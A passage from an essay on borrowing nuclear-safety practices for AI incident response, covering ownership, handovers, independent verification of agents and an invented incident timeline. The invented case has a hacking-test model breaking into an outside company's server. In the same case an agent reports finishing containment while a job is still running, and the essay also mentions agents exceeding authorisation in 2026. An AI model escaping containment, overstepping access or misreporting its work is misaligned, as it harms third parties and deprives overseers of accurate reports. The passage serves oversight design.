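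A plant may run the same pump for decades, with engineers reviewing any changes to it, whereas an AI developer can change a model between Monday's evaluation and Thursday's release. If the register records only that "the model" passed, nobody can tell which version did. A second copy of a model is also a weaker backup than a second generator, because two generators seldom fail together, while two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

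### The arguments over borrowing

Most of the published debate about what AI can learn from nuclear history concerns treaties and weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons and sorts them into four groups. Only one group deals with safety regulation inside a country, the closest of the four to how a nuclear plant runs.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy "the most direct parallel" to advanced AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause damage too large for ordinary compensation and both need rules in place before an accident. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that AI developers should have to show that their risks are below an acceptable level. As part of that evidence, it suggests independent assessments of safety culture like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at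 nuclear facilities. The assessors look at, for example, how staff report risks and whether managers provide enough resources.

Critics cited by Hatz, including Kaushik, Stewart, and Klyman and Piliero, reply that the two technologies are too different. They point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in nuclear weapons. Experts also disagree more about the risks of AI. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases don't match closely, for example by showing which policies would not work.

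Her answer is persuasive but incomplete. Learning that nuclear completion times don't transfer is useful, because a company then knows to test its own time limits. But her answer does not show that any particular nuclear practice would work in a new setting. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* takes a middle position, accepting the principle of several layers of protection but concluding that reactor safety "is not a good model to copy directly".

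The critics' points matter more for some practices than for others. The difficulty of detecting software is a serious objection to an international inspectorate, but it has little to do with whether an engineer going off duty should hear a colleague say "I own it." That practice exists because people forget and because they assume someone else is acting, which can happen at AI companies too. Proof of completion is harder to carry over, because an operator can watch a generator start, while an engineer has to run a test to know whether a model has lost its network access.

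A more awkward objection to relying on a register is that organisations have followed their own rules and still had disasters. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people come to accept a risky practice after it repeatedly causes no harm. NASA's engineers had recorded erosion in the rocket seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face the same pressures. They consider extra rules or accountability "unlikely to be sufficient on their own", because people can come to accept risky practices while still following procedure.

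A company could fill in every field of its register and still gradually relax its standards. It might extend one deadline by a day for a good reason, see nothing go wrong, and approve the next extension with less argument. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a related problem in nuclear power. Juraku and Sugawara found that Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued.

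Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report outside the chain of managers who want to ship the product and have the power to delay it. They also want companies to require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, which amounts to a series of hold points. They acknowledge that the signs of drift they describe, such as safety researchers leaving and companies rewriting their policies, could also come from organisations that are learning. To distinguish learning from drift, they suggest checking whether each policy revision followed new safety information or a competitor's move.

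A company could apply the same test to its register by listing every extended deadline, with its original date, next to the company's launch dates. If the extensions cluster just before launches, somebody outside the product team should find out why.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cautions against trying to install a nuclear "safety culture" as if it were a component. Culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but people still have to carry them out. The paper also describes how engineers involve habitual critics who dwell on the worst case, a practice that is easy to copy. A test team could invite one to its pre-job briefing and have that person answer the question about what is most likely to go wrong.

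### When an agent does the work

An engineer who owns an action and gives the work to an AI agent should remain the owner, just as a maintenance supervisor does when a mechanic repairs a generator. The agent can say it owns the action, but the company can't go back to it a week later to ask what happened, and may have replaced the model by then. If the agent starts other agents, the same engineer is responsible for their work.

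An AI agent can keep working all night after its owner has gone to bed, so someone on duty has to accept responsibility for the run at each handover. If nobody does, the software should pause the agent. The owner decides beforehand how to pause it safely, because stopping halfway through a password change, for instance, could leave a system unsecured.

The deputy should be a person too. A second agent can do useful checking, but if it uses the same model or reads only the first agent's report, it has what the handbook terms high dependence on the first agent and may miss the same error.

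*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on studies of how human organisations deal with unforeseen situations, either by planning beforehand or by adapting as they go. For an agent carrying out a safety action, planning beforehand is usually better, because an agent that improvises may go beyond what its owner authorised, as agents did in the 2026 incidents. The agent's account should therefore give it only the access the action requires, and no power to edit the logs used as evidence of what it did, so that these limits don't depend on the agent remembering them.

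An agent's statement that it has finished is a claim for the owner to check. The best check uses a source that the agent cannot alter:

| The agent reports | Weak check | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| "I stopped the test" | Read the agent's summary | Look at the computer system's own list of running jobs |
| "I blocked network access" | Read the new setting | From inside the test, try to reach an outside address that the company owns, and confirm that the attempt fails |
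| "I notified the company" | Find the sent e-mail | Get the name of the person there who confirmed the facts |
| "All the safety tests passed" | Count the ticks | Rerun a random sample and compare the model version |

Reading the agent's report more carefully is a poor substitute. Paradies reproduces figures that Ray Panko of the University of Hawaii compiled on how often people catch mistakes. In a nuclear simulator exercise, workers noticed about two-thirds of the errors in carrying out an action but none of the errors in diagnosing the problem. One exercise can't establish a general rate, but it illustrates the danger of an agent that misunderstands the task and then describes its work clearly and consistently.

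When an agent's work is too extensive for a person to check in full, the owner can check every step that would be hard to undo and a random sample of the rest. If that still takes longer than the deadline allows, the company should give the agent a smaller job or start the work earlier.

### An invented case: Friday at 17:40

The following invented case shows how the entries fit together. It is not evidence that a real company would carry them out.

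At 17:40 on Friday 5 March 2027, Moreau, an engineer in San Francisco, is reading the network log of a hacking test when she sees that the model has logged in to a server belonging to a shipping company in Rotterdam. Her test team works only in San Francisco. The incident team works around the clock from San Francisco, Singapore and London. Each office is on duty from 10:00 to 18:00 local time, so Singapore takes over in 20 minutes.

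All times in the register are London time. The first two deadlines come from the developer's own rules. The third is the EU Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company treats the breach as serious until its lawyers decide otherwise, so the time they take to decide counts toward the five days.

| Field | Containment | Notice to the company | Notice to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
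| Action | Stop every copy of the test and block its route out | Tell the shipping company's security desk what happened and which server is affected | Send an initial report to the EU's AI Office |
| Clock started | Saturday 6 March, 01:40 | Saturday 6 March, 01:40 | Saturday 6 March, 01:40 |
| Deadline | Saturday 02:40 | Saturday 05:40 | Thursday 11 March, 01:40 |
| Owner | Moreau, until the action is closed | Adeyemi, San Francisco. From 02:00, Lim, Singapore | Adeyemi. From 02:00, Tan, Singapore. From 10:00, Brandt, a lawyer on the incident team in London |
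| Deputy | Tan | Tan | Lim. From 10:00, Whitlock, London |
| Half the time gone | 02:10: Tan reads the system's own job list | 03:40: Tan asks Lim who took the call | Monday 13:40: Whitlock asks to see the draft |
| Three quarters gone | 02:25: the head of infrastructure takes charge | 04:40: the head of security calls the company's executives | Tuesday 19:40: the general counsel steps in |
| Fallback | By 02:30: start disconnecting all the test computers, which takes 10 minutes | 05:16: ask the Dutch national cybersecurity centre to reach the company | Wednesday 13:40: send the report with the gaps marked |
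| Proof of completion | No test jobs on the list, and a failed attempt to reach an outside address | Name of the person who repeated the facts back, and the time | The AI Office's confirmation of receipt |

Containment stays with Moreau although the incident team changes shift, because the action is due within the hour and she knows the test. The other two actions pass from office to office. Events then run as follows:

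| London | San Francisco | Singapore | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat 01:40 | Fri 17:40 | Sat 09:40 | Moreau stops the run she can see and phones Adeyemi, the incident lead |
| Sat 01:45 | Fri 17:45 | Sat 09:45 | Moreau says, "I own containment." She tells an agent to stop all other copies of the test |
| Sat 01:55 | Fri 17:55 | Sat 09:55 | The agent reports that it has stopped 24 jobs and finished. Moreau leaves the entry open |
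| Sat 01:57 | Fri 17:57 | Sat 09:57 | On a video call, Lim accepts the notice to the company and Tan accepts the notice to the regulator, both from 02:00. Tan also accepts the containment check |
| Sat 02:10 | Fri 18:10 | Sat 10:10 | Tan opens the job list and finds a 25th job still running, under another project's name |
| Sat 02:12 | Fri 18:12 | Sat 10:12 | Tan calls the head of infrastructure, who orders staff to disconnect all the test computers |
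| Sat 02:22 | Fri 18:22 | Sat 10:22 | The computers are offline. Moreau stops the 25th job and tries to reach an outside address from inside the test. The attempt fails |
| Sat 02:26 | Fri 18:26 | Sat 10:26 | Tan checks the job list again and closes containment, 14 minutes before the deadline |
| Sat 02:41 | Fri 18:41 | Sat 10:41 | Lim phones Rotterdam. The duty security officer repeats the server's address and gives her name |
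| Sat 10:00 | Sat 02:00 | Sat 18:00 | Tan hands over to Brandt by phone. Brandt says, "I own the AI Office report, due Thursday 01:40 London time" |
| Mon 13:40 | Mon 05:40 | Mon 21:40 | Whitlock reads the draft, which lacks only the cause |
| Tue 16:00 | Tue 08:00 | Wed 00:00 | Brandt sends the report, and the AI Office confirms receipt |

Tan caught the failure because she checked a list the agent could not edit. If she had phoned Moreau instead, Moreau would probably have read her the agent's report. Tan also escalated as soon as she saw the extra job, without waiting for the three-quarter point.

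Using a single time zone in the register prevented another mistake. If Tan had written the regulator's deadline in Singapore time, as Thursday 09:40, a colleague in San Francisco who read it as local time would have been 16 hours late.

Some work remains after the three entries are closed. Somebody has to find out why the agent's list omitted the 25th job, and somebody has to answer the shipping company's questions. Moreau's manager opens a new entry for each task, and another for restarting the test. That last entry is a hold point, so the test computers stay offline until someone outside the test team confirms that each one is isolated.
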